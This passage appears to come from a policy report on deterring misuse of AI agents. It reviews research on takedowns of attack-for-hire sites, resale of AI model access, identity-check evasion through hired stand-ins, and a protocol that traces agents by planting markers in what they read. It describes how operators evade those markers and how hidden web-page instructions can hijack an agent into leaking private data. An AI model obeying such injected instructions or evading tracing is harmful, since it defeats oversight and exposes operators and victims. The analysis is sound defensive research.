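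In one of the Center's examples, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had taken up other crimes.

The Center attributes these results to the effort of moving. If the local supermarket installs better security, a casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant one. Offenders prefer places and methods they know, and only the most motivated will learn new ones. Online, an offender can find another website with one search, and it works much like the old one. Displacement is also harder to see online, because a researcher can count burglaries on the next two blocks but has no equivalent place to look for a fraudster who has changed platforms. The Center mentions that street offenders might move to internet fraud unnoticed.

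Some obstacles to displacement remain online. After PayPal closed accounts that attack-for-hire sites used to collect payments, only 11% of one large site's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited in *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019).

### What the sites sell

Attack-for-hire sites, or booters, sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with so much traffic that real users can't get through. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that customers use booters to knock opponents out of online games and to disrupt school exams, and that many wrongly believe this is legal. Sellers encourage the belief by claiming to offer stress tests for servers.

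In a common type of attack, an attack-for-hire website, or booter, sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim. The victim sees traffic from machines whose owners know nothing about the attack, while the booter's database holds the buyer's account and orders. Similarly, an AI agent's victim sees the agent's traffic, while the model's provider holds the operator's account and instructions. Unlike the provider, though, the booter's owner is also a criminal and has no wish to help the police.

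Researchers count these attacks by running decoy servers that look badly configured. The decoys record which address is under attack but not who ordered the attack, so figures for individual countries are based on where the victims are. Collier and colleagues assume that attackers and victims are often in the same country, since most victims seem to be home users and gamers.

### Five drops in attacks, 2016 to 2018

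Collier and colleagues modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal variation and steady growth. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, and matched each to an event.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
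| British court sentences a teenager over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The largest drop followed a sentencing, although Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. They discount this drop because other events were disrupting the market at the time and because the effect varied so much between countries. Attacks on Polish victims fell by 47%, but attacks on victims in France and Russia did not change significantly. The vDOS sentencing had no significant effect in the United States or Germany.

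The researchers first looked for drops in attacks and then for events that matched them, so the table leaves out enforcement that wasn't followed by a drop. This makes enforcement look more reliable than it was. In April 2017, for example, a British court sentenced the 19-year-old owner of another booter to 24 months, and the model shows no separate effect from the sentence.

The longest effect came from HackForums closing its booter section after an FBI agent telephoned the forum's owner. No one was arrested. Buyers lost the place where they found sellers and compared services, and a replacement forum attracted only about 800 members.

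Seizing a single booter, Webstresser, had less effect. Some of the smaller sites that bought capacity from it also disappeared, but the market recovered within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, which Collier and colleagues attribute to reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

In December 2018, the FBI closed two of the three largest booters. The third eventually took about 60% of the market. Some customers moved to small sites, which could not handle the demand and stopped working properly. In March, one of the seized booters returned under a similar name, and attacks began to grow again.

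*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same action using traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) adds that the owner of one site had registered a spare address before the seizure, and within three days of it the new address was among the million most visited in the world.

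### Adverts that warned buyers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, with both indexed to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign the slope fell to −0.1 for Britain and rose to 6.8 for the United States. Attacks on Britain stayed flat until August, then started growing again. The whole campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

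The United States is a reasonable comparison because buyers in both countries speak English and use many of the same forums, so a shock to the market should affect both. But this evidence comes from one campaign in one country, and Vu and colleagues report that later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed, short-term results.

Attacks on Britain stopped growing but did not fall, which suggests that the adverts discouraged new buyers while existing customers carried on. Collier and colleagues argue that the adverts corrected a belief that booters were harmless and legal, and did not change anyone's calculation of risk, so this was not deterrence in the classical sense. That distinction is hard to maintain in Becker's model, because someone who thinks an act is legal puts the probability of punishment, p, at zero, and a warning raises it.

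The British adverts reached people while they were looking for an attack-for-hire site, when a warning was most relevant. AI providers could cheaply do the same by warning customers whose requests begin to look like misuse. Operators who already know that what they are doing is illegal would learn less from a warning.

The NCA later set up fake booters to make buyers distrust every seller. People who registered received a warning that they had been dealing with the police, and officers visited a few in person. The fake sites had 7,001 visits in the two months around a wave of seizures in December 2022, but interest faded after about a week. Police could try the same in the market for anonymous AI accounts, where a buyer can't easily tell a criminal supplier from an officer posing as one.

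### Seized sites that came back

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, the NCA and the Dutch police began a much larger operation. They seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. In May 2023 they seized another 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already closed once.

Vu and colleagues worked with the police and hosted the page that visitors to the seized addresses saw, so they could count those visitors directly. They also monitored the booters' Telegram channels for new addresses.

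| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until they came back | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Fall in attacks worldwide | 20–40%, for about six weeks | None clearly measurable |

Attacks fell significantly after the first wave in all four of the researchers' data sources. Weekly attacks dropped from about 45,000 to 25,000 on one network of decoys and from 80,000 to 40,000 on another. The booters' own counters, which cover every type of attack, showed a proportionally smaller drop, from 55 million to 45 million.

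The police may not have caused all of this drop. Police time their operations for Christmas because they expect more attacks over the holidays, but two of the four sources also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, even though most used nearly the same name. Attacks nevertheless returned to their old level within about six weeks, so other sellers must have replaced most of the lost supply. Two booters that accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, and new small sites opened. Many buyers already knew of alternatives, as a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other.

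Police have continued the campaign, seizing 27 booters, arresting three operators and identifying 300 users in December 2024. News headlines collected by Aviatrix, a security company, report that 53 more web addresses were seized in 2026 and that European police emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop.

### When the offender is in another country

Police who trace an offender abroad can't search his home or arrest him there, so they have to ask the other country for help. The usual sequence is:

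1. They ask the other country to have the relevant records preserved, since a company may otherwise delete them within weeks.
2. They send a formal request for the evidence. Officials in the other country check it against their own law, and often need a court order before a company hands anything over. Many countries help only if the act is a crime there too.
3. If the evidence supports a charge, they request extradition, which means handing over the suspect for trial. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. Some of those prosecute them at home, but others do nothing.

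The fourth of the report's five links, being within a court's reach, therefore depends on several conditions. A case can fail because a request arrives after the logs have been deleted, because the two countries define the offence differently, or because a government protects the suspect, as it might if the suspect works for it.

The Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, was the first international treaty on these problems. Its members agree to outlaw the same basic computer crimes and to help each other preserve and collect evidence. Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang tested whether the treaty deters attacks, using a sample of denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries, recorded on 177 days between 2004 and 2008 (summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology; HKUST, 2017).

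Hui, Kim and Wang found that enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. They found no similar effect in countries that enforced it but opted out of some of its provisions on international cooperation. This suggests that international cooperation mattered more than domestic laws, although countries that opt out may differ in other ways.

Hui, Kim and Wang also found that attacks moved to countries outside the convention. An attacker can shift his attacks without leaving home by choosing victims whose police can't easily get evidence from his country. This displacement makes a treaty look more effective than it is. Suppose members and non-members each suffer 1,000 attacks, and 60 attacks move from members to non-members. Members now suffer 940 attacks and non-members 1,060. Members have 11% fewer attacks than non-members, but the world total is still 2,000. Hui, Kim and Wang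 tested for displacement, so their result is not necessarily produced by this effect, but the benefit to the world must be smaller than the benefit to members.

*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier working paper by two of the same researchers, used data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country by between 16% and 25%. Countries chose whether to join, which is a problem for both studies because a government that takes cybercrime seriously enough to sign a treaty may also be improving its police and its networks.

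Russia never joined the Budapest convention and does not extradite its citizens. Collier and colleagues say this might explain why the Webstresser arrests had no significant effect on attacks there. They write that attacks there also did not drop significantly after the FBI's action in December 2018, but their own estimates show attacks on Russian victims falling by 33% for nine weeks.

A newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, is open to every state. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. It could create a legal route for requests between countries that have no other agreement, but it can't make governments willing to cooperate. Wang (2024), in *Global (re-)framing of cybercrime*, concludes that the Budapest convention is the only existing regional arrangement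 with the institutional capacity to shape what counts as cybercrime. Building similar capacity around the UN treaty will probably take years.

### Acting on companies within reach

The booter seizures avoided most of these difficulties. The FBI did not need to find the owners, because American companies controlled the web addresses. Of the 49 addresses seized in December 2022, 43 had been registered in the United States, 40 of them through one company, Namecheap.

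Sellers may have started moving to foreign companies. By May 2023, only nine of the 13 seized addresses were American registrations, and seven were with Namecheap. The numbers are small, but one would expect such a move from sellers who had just lost an American address. Police had already left one booter out of the first wave because its addresses and hosting were both outside the United States.

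*Cybersecurity and the fight against cybercrime* describes a similar shift in the European Union, which has kept its criminal laws but relies increasingly on administrative rules that protect important infrastructure in advance. For AI agents, regulators can reach the provider, unless the operator can switch to a foreign provider or an open-weight model.

### Which buyers stopped, and why sellers returned

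The buyers who stopped were most likely the casual ones. Few visitors to the seized sites tried to hide. Only 2.3% of visits came through public proxies, which conceal a user's internet address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Police could probably have traced many of these people, but they believe most users are minors and generally prefer to warn them. Vu and colleagues found that the belief that booting was legal had largely disappeared from HackForums, and that users there were more afraid of arrest than five years earlier.

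A smaller group was harder to discourage. After the second wave of seizures, visits to the sites that had returned after the first wave fell by 70% but recovered within two weeks. The researchers could not follow individuals, so they can't say how many lost visitors gave up and how many went to another seller. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that turning booters from an easy tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals would be a success.

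Sellers were likely to lose a site but unlikely to be arrested. The first wave closed 48 booters and led to seven arrests. A new web address costs a few dollars, and the median time between registering one and reopening was eight hours in the first wave and two hours in the second. Owners gave customers a few free days to make up for the interruption.

Booter owners lost more from customers leaving than from the seizure itself. Suppose a booter earns $3,000 a month and loses 85% of its business when it changes address. The owner now earns $450, which still easily covers a new address and a day's work, so he will reopen unless he fears arrest or has something better to do. Most booters earn very little, and 23 of the 48 seized in the first wave never returned under a recognisable name. After one of them closed, its owner wrote on Telegram that the income was risky and unsustainable. Former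 sellers posted messages offering a booter's source code for sale and looking for freelance programming work. An owner with those skills has less reason to reopen than one with no legal alternative.

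## Identity checks at AI providers and the resale of access

Unlike booters, AI providers have reason to check who their customers are. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. This check is meant to ensure that an account belongs to the person who uses it, which SIM registration often failed to do. But people could already buy access to Claude from unofficial resellers, usually for much less than Anthropic charges.

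### What Anthropic asks for and what the law requires

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify themselves when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to review an appeal, and says it gives identity data to outsiders only in response to valid legal process. A fraud victim therefore can't look up the name of an agent's operator, but a court can order Anthropic to reveal it.

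Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who wrote about the resale of access for the newsletter ChinaTalk, calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identity this thoroughly. Anthropic checks only some users, so most avoid the burden that South Korea's law placed on everyone who wanted to comment. But checking selectively also leaves gaps. Qian was still able to use Claude in mainland China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it, without triggering a check.

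Anthropic cites "legal obligations" as one reason for the checks but names no law. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* says the company "elected" to adopt the policy, given growing criminal abuse and emerging rules on user accountability. Some states and countries require age checks, but these only have to establish that a user is old enough.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted access directly, using export-control law to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent framework governs when the government may do this. Such an order controls who gets a model but creates no standing duty to check each customer's identity. The checks therefore seem largely voluntary, so Anthropic could relax them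 if they drove away too many customers.

### Access at a tenth of the official price

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI serves mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms based in places it doesn't serve. Chinese developers get around these restrictions through businesses they call transfer stations, which use accounts they control to pass a customer's requests to an American model and send back the answers. Qian found that transfer stations usually charge 70–90% less than the official price.

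Matt Lenhard, a software engineer who had dealt with this kind of abuse at work, found even larger discounts. His *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) tracked 49 services and ranked them by median discount. One offer sold $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which is 0.13 yuan (about 2 US cents) per dollar of usage, a discount of roughly 98%. Lenhard describes this as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which can't be right, because it would make the reseller far more expensive than Anthropic.

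Resellers also operate in English. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes several months of research at Okta, a company that sells login software. Closer to the legal market, brokers buy unused credits from startups and resell them. Lenhard (2026) learned this by emailing some of the brokers, and describes it in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*

| Source | What was on sale | Price as a share of the official price |
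|---|---|---|
| Qian | Chinese transfer stations | Usually 10–30% |
| Lenhard, June | The ten cheapest of 49 Chinese services | 2–6% |
| Kirk | Services advertised on criminal forums and messaging apps | Sometimes 10–30% |
| Lenhard, August | Access offered to startups | 50–60% |

Resellers can charge so little because they pay little themselves. They use free credit meant for new customers, split flat-rate subscriptions between several buyers, and sometimes pay with stolen cards. According to Qian, they also make money by secretly substituting a cheaper model and by selling records of customers' prompts and the answers. Chinese developers told her that the real profit comes from these records, but she could not verify that resellers sell them systematically.

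At these prices, an operator in the Chinese market pays less for access through a stranger's account than through his own, so he would have a reason to use the stranger's account even if nobody could trace him. The earlier calculation of what anonymity is worth doesn't hold there, because it assumed that hiding costs extra.

The discount depends on competition among sellers. In Russia, which OpenAI also doesn't serve, buyers pay more than the official price for Claude accounts that may not work, according to *Код вне доступа* ("Code out of reach") in the newspaper Izvestia (2026).

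### How large the market is

Nobody has a reliable total for resold access, but partial counts suggest a large business. In February 2026 Anthropic reported one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

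Some of the best evidence on resale comes from academic papers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the code published with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that paid for access to a language model, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers, at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, then traced the resellers' addresses to other projects and identified 17 services used in 187 papers. These counts include only researchers who published their code, so they are weak evidence about criminals, but they show that ordinary professionals use the market openly.

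The services that advertise to English-speaking criminals appear to be much smaller. One exposed its user statistics by mistake, and it had 881 users, 872 of them active, according to Okta's technical report.

Criminals also steal access from paying customers. In August 2026 Okta analysed login data that malicious software had copied from 5,871 computers in 162 countries, and found thousands of still-valid logins for large technology and AI companies. The account owners pay for whatever the buyers use, and Kirk mentions one bill of $25,000 and another of nearly $1 million.

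### Renting a face

Anthropic's identity checks have created demand for people who will pass them on someone else's behalf. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* ("Claude's passport control has spawned a strange business"), reports that Chinese sellers use synthetic documents and also look for real people to act as account owners. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), based on the Telegram channel Baza, describes a similar trade in Russia that uses documents from citizens of other former Soviet states.

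Qian writes that human agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people. She bases this on informal conversations and desk research, and gives no number of recruits. But there is a precedent in Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that each user is a different human being. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya were sold on a black market for under $30.

If a verified Claude account required paying a recruit $30, the identity check would make anonymity far more expensive. That is about a hundred times what a buyer pays to get past the phone code used by many other platforms, which is less than 30 US cents. But Claude's top subscription costs $200 a month, so the recruit would add at most 15% to the first month's bill, and customers sharing an account could split that amount. Recruits, like the sellers of registered SIM cards, can charge little because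 they expect little trouble, and American investigators are unlikely to pursue someone in rural Kenya over a Claude account.

The recruit may underestimate the risk. Qian warns that a seller can reuse the recruit's face and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving them to face the legal consequences.

The trade suggests that the checks have some effect, since people wouldn't pay a stand-in to pass a check they could easily avoid. Whether the checks have reduced resale is less clear. Lenhard and Okta found large discounts dating from two months or more after the checks began. If the checks had caused a severe shortage of accounts, prices should have risen by then. However, none of these studies tracked prices over time, and the checks covered only some users.

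Okta recommends that providers require passkeys (login credentials tied to a device), a technology it sells. It reports that it has not seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But it concedes that they won't stop a determined person from opening an account, so they would do more against automated sign-ups than against paid recruits.

### Most buyers are not hiding a crime

Lenhard found three main reasons for buying resold access: low prices, blocked access, and distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The first two apply to most of the individual buyers Qian describes, who include professors, students, hobbyists and employees of technology companies. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. These people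 are breaking Anthropic's rules, but few would interest an investigator looking for fraudsters.

Lenhard's list does not include hiding misuse. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that Lenhard's main source was one thread on a Chinese forum. People posting in public have good reason not to mention fraud. Okta does list "some degree of anonymity" among the attractions, along with payment in cryptocurrency and sign-up without personal details. Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly use the same methods as a developer in a blocked country, but nobody has measured what share of buyers want to conceal a crime.

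Even if few buyers of resold access intend harm, the others help to hide them. Their payments keep resellers in business, and their harmless requests make the harmful ones harder to spot. They also turn to resellers because of high prices and national borders, so stricter tracing would not remove their demand.

### What resale does to a trace

A provider that traces an action to a reseller's account has found the reseller's account but not the customer who used it. For the English-language service that exposed its statistics, a trace could leave 872 possible users. Qian adds that the provider sees the reseller's internet address instead of the customer's. Harmful patterns are also harder to spot when a reseller spreads requests over many accounts.

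The reseller's own server often holds the missing information. Almost all the services Lenhard examined run on one of two open-source programs, which manage each customer's account, usage and billing. Chinese customers often pay through WeChat or Alipay, which creates another record. An investigator with access to both sets of records might be able to identify the buyer, much as police can learn about an attack-for-hire site's customers from its database.

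The reseller's records are hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 services they studied were run by individuals who could not be clearly identified, and that only one service had a valid company registration. An American court has little power over such a business in China, and the seller has nothing to gain from helping. Investigators may therefore be unable to identify an operator even if he lives in the same city as his victim, because the only record of his name is abroad.

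A stolen login, like a SIM card registered with stolen data, leads investigators to the wrong person. Kirk writes that such theft makes it "far harder" to trace malicious activity to its true source. The victim has a reason to investigate, though, because they are eventually billed for the thief's use.

Closing one account does little harm to a reseller that has many. Qian writes that suppliers can help set up a replacement within hours. The booters that police closed in December 2022 came back about as quickly. Qian also found that most participants handle only one or two steps of the trade, so removing one participant leaves the others in business.

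Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to go after the resellers. So far the government has promised little. A July column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mocked an official plan that committed the government only to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable for large-scale distillation. The column also predicted that dismantling the market would be hard.

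Intermediaries could act sooner, as they did against booters, but they are not always willing to. Okta alerted Cloudflare, an American company whose network handled traffic for the exposed service. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one of the service's addresses but, as of 16 July, had declined to act on another.

### Poor service as a deterrent

Models can perform much worse when accessed through resellers. In the CISPA research, which Qian describes as an audit of 17 resellers, Zhang and colleagues tested only three of them in depth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical exam benchmark when they bought access from Google, and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

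They also tried to identify the models on sale from their answers to chosen questions. Of 24 models offered by the three services, 11 failed this test and another three differed substantially from the official version. A failed test fits with the scores and with buyers' complaints about "dumbed-down" answers, but it doesn't prove that the seller swapped the model.

A buyer who pays a tenth of the official price can tolerate a lot of cheating, because even if half of what he buys is fake, the genuine half costs him only a fifth of the official price. A greater problem is that he may not know which half is genuine. This matters to someone running a long, complicated attack, but much less to someone who needs thousands of passable scam messages. The resold models also handled harmful requests inconsistently, with some giving less harmful answers than the official version and others scoring nearly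 twice as high for harmfulness.

The reseller can also read everything that passes through its service. This puts a developer's company secrets at risk, and it leaves a record of a fraudster's crimes with a stranger. Some Chinese developers warn about blackmail. Because the reseller might betray him, the fraudster is more likely to be punished, and police could raise that likelihood further by seizing the reseller's server.

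Finally, access can disappear without notice. Four of the 17 services in the CISPA study had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote, and providers can shut down the underlying accounts at any moment, which would stop an agent in the middle of a task. Some sellers never deliver. Okta's researchers dealt with a vendor who offered an account for $40 in cryptocurrency but turned out to be a scammer already banned from a criminal forum.

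These drawbacks probably deter some opportunists, who can't tell a good seller from a bad one. A professional can test several sellers and treat the losses as a cost of doing business.

### Models that nobody hosts

An operator who runs an open-weight model on his own machines avoids both the identity check and the reseller. Without a provider's records, an investigator has to rely on other evidence, such as payments and internet connections.

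The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that attackers were using open models and resold access. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* covers software that lets AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. Security testers originally used this software to check their own organisations' defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's finding that attacks have become cheaper largely because the software is widely available and attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (an API is the connection through which software uses a model).

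The NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, across several sectors. The agents were faster and more thorough than people and cheap to run in large numbers, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. They were also easy to detect, and the NCSC thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

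This is good evidence that attackers use untraceable models, but weaker evidence that they do so because of tracing. Martin doesn't separate open models from resellers, and the NCSC stresses that both are cheap. Some attackers would have chosen an open model anyway because it costs less or doesn't refuse their requests.

Open-weight models are sometimes within regulators' reach. Zhang and colleagues note that many leading models are proprietary or need too much computing power for users to run themselves. Someone who wants to run a large open model may have to rent computers from a company, which will have an account and a payment record for them. But the company may not see what the model is doing, so it may have no record to match with a victim's complaint.

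### Is it a gain if criminals have to use worse tools?

Supporters of identity checks can accept all this and still argue that the checks are worthwhile. If checks push criminals from the best models to weaker or more expensive ones, some attacks will fail and others won't be worth attempting. Guerette and Bowers's review of street crime supports the general point, since the measures they studied usually prevented more crime than they moved elsewhere.

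The argument about cost is weak for the attacks the British NCSC describes. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports a laboratory test by its Dutch counterpart. Artex, the program the British NCSC says is attracting the most attention, took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for about €2. If a worse model made the attack ten times as expensive, it would still cost only €20. An outdated server is an easy target, but the British NCSC's account suggests that attackers are finding many of those.

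The argument about capability is stronger, but how strong depends on the gap between open and closed models. The Singapore Consensus put that gap at 3 to 12 months, and it may be narrowing. In June, WIRED reported that Chinese open models still trailed the best closed models in independent tests. In September, *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) said that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had "pulled within reach" of the leading American ones.

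Even a gap of a few months can matter when the best models improve suddenly. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If open models remain 3 to 12 months behind, they will reach that level between March and December 2027. Until then, keeping criminals away from the best models would give defenders time to use those models to find and repair weaknesses.

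The benefit is therefore a delay, which matters most for the newest and most dangerous capabilities. Today's open models are already good enough for a romance scam or an attack on an unpatched server, so for those the delay is over. Defenders also have to use the time well. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

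Resale shortens the delay, because a criminal who can buy access to a genuine frontier model for a tenth of its official price doesn't have to wait for an open model to catch up. To get the full benefit of the delay, providers would have to make resold access to their most capable models scarce, even if they tolerated some resale of older ones.

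## Tracing an agent through its provider's records

An identity check establishes who a provider's customers are, but not which customer's agent sent a particular scam message. The victim, who has the message, and the provider, which has the account, must work together to connect the two. In 2026, Chocron and colleagues designed and tested a way to do this.

Watermarks, statistical patterns that a provider hides in its model's output, can't close this gap because at best they show which model wrote a message, and many customers share the same model. Only the provider can link a message to an account, and it needs something to search its logs for. Chocron and colleagues therefore plant a signal in what the agent reads, so that the signal ends up in the provider's logs.

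### How the search works

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as a police agency, that providers have registered in advance.
2. The authorised body puts a distinctive marker into something the agent will read, and notes the time.
3. The agent passes the text to its model, so the provider logs the marker under the operator's account.
4. The authorised body sends the marker and the time to providers that might host the model. Each one searches the sessions that were active around then, a session being a series of requests from one account.
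5. A provider that finds the marker either handles the matter itself, for example by warning the operator, or gives the account details to the authorised body.

Suppose an investigator takes over a victim's chat with a romance-scam agent and mentions, at 14:32, a parcel with the made-up number RV-4471-QK. The provider then searches the sessions active between 14:30 and 14:40 for that number. If exactly one contains it, the provider has very probably found the agent's account. The provider can also search for a phrase from the victim's own earlier messages, if the phrase is long enough that nobody else was likely to send it at the time.

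Some agents don't accept messages from strangers, so the authorised body has to leave marked files or web pages where the agent will probably go next, with an alert that records when something opens them. This is easy if the agent keeps harassing one person, and harder if it only tends to pick a certain kind of target. It can also identify the wrong customer, because another customer's agent may read the same page in the same few minutes.

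A marker can also be a general quality of the text, such as its topic, style or organisation. The provider looks for these markers with a classifier, a small program trained to recognise them. One such marker is weak evidence, because many customers write about the same things in the same style. The authorised body therefore plants several, chosen at random from a larger pool, and the provider reports a match only if enough of them appear in one session.

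The protocol doesn't cover open-weight models that operators run on their own hardware, because no provider logs them.

### Test results

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on chats and forum threads that a language model had written for 42 scenarios, half of them malicious. They also used 10,000 real web pages and 15 hacking exercises in which an agent had to find a hidden piece of text.

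When the agent passed messages to its model unchanged, exact-text markers in chats and forums identified the right session almost every time, with almost no false matches. The markers were much less reliable against a simulated operator trying to avoid tracing. The main text says about 20% of the markers survived, while an appendix says around 60%.

The results for markers carried by meaning were better in that situation:

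| Setting | Markers planted | Markers needed for a match | Right session found | Found despite attempts to evade | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 | 7 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking exercises | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | Close to 0% |

Tracing was harder on forums because long threads contain more text that can match by accident. To keep false matches to 1%, the researchers had to require about 13 of the 20 markers, and the search then found only about 73% of the right sessions.

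Chocron and colleagues argue that evading tracing makes an agent less effective because the markers sit in content the agent needs. In one test on the hacking exercises, the agent succeeded in 4 of 45 attempts when its operator tried to evade tracing, compared with 23 of 45 when the operator did not. But in another test on the same exercises, the success rate fell only from 42% to 31%. The agent ran on a small model, so these figures may not hold for the best models.

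The search seems to need a manageable amount of computing, because it covers only the sessions active in the chosen window, not the provider's whole archive. In tests, search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions and roughly halved when the program compared tokens (the numbered pieces of text that models work with) instead of letters. However, the largest test covered 13,000 sessions, and Chocron and colleagues expect providers to have millions running at once.

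At that scale, even a low rate of false matches is a problem. If a million sessions are active in the window, a 1% rate would match about 10,000 innocent sessions as well as the guilty one. Even the web result, with no false matches in about 7,000 pages, is compatible with a true rate of 0.04%, or around 400 in a million. Repeating the procedure would help, and if errors were independent, a second round at 1% would leave 100 innocent sessions and a third would leave one. But errors probably aren't independent, since a customer whose chats resemble the suspect's in one round is likely to have similar chats in the next.

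The search ranks the matching sessions, and staff review the top few, because Chocron and colleagues do not want the provider to punish anyone automatically. That list should be very short for chats with exact-text markers, but for markers carried by meaning, its length on a real provider's traffic is unknown.

### Why errors matter for deterrence

Becker's inequality, as used so far, assumes that an honest operator is never punished. If he might be, the offence pays when

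b > (p − q) × S

where p is the chance of a sanction if he misuses his agent and q is the chance if he doesn't. Only the difference deters him, because he faces q either way.

The figures below extend the earlier invented example of an operator who uses his own account under strong tracing, with b = 1,000 and S = 20,000. In the second row, 60% of the sanctions that should have fallen on guilty operators fall on someone else, and every operator, guilty or not, also has a 2% chance of being punished for someone else's act.

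| | Sanction if he misuses the agent (p) | Sanction if he doesn't (q) | Difference | Cost that misuse adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 12.15% | 0% | 12.15 points | 2,430 |
| Many errors | 6.86% | 2% | 4.86 points | 972 |

Misuse stops being profitable when it adds 5 percentage points to his risk. In the second row, misuse leaves him 372 worse off on average and honesty leaves him 400 worse off, so he still does better by misusing the agent. He is not deterred even though p is 6.86%, because the 5-point threshold applies to the increase in his risk and not to p itself.

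An error rate of 60% is extreme, but if the offence brought in 2,000 instead of 1,000, a rate of 18% would be enough to make it profitable.

The 2% risk cancels out because it applies whatever he does. Most of the damage comes from guilty operators escaping when someone else is blamed. This can happen with stolen or resold accounts even if the provider's search works perfectly.

Hijacked agents are a harder case. A web page can contain hidden instructions that redirect an honest operator's agent, for example to send private data to an attacker. The trace correctly identifies the operator, but punishing the operator doesn't deter the attacker. Punishment might still lead operators to secure their agents better, but they have little reason to if careful operators get hijacked about as often as careless ones.

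### When better attribution weakens deterrence

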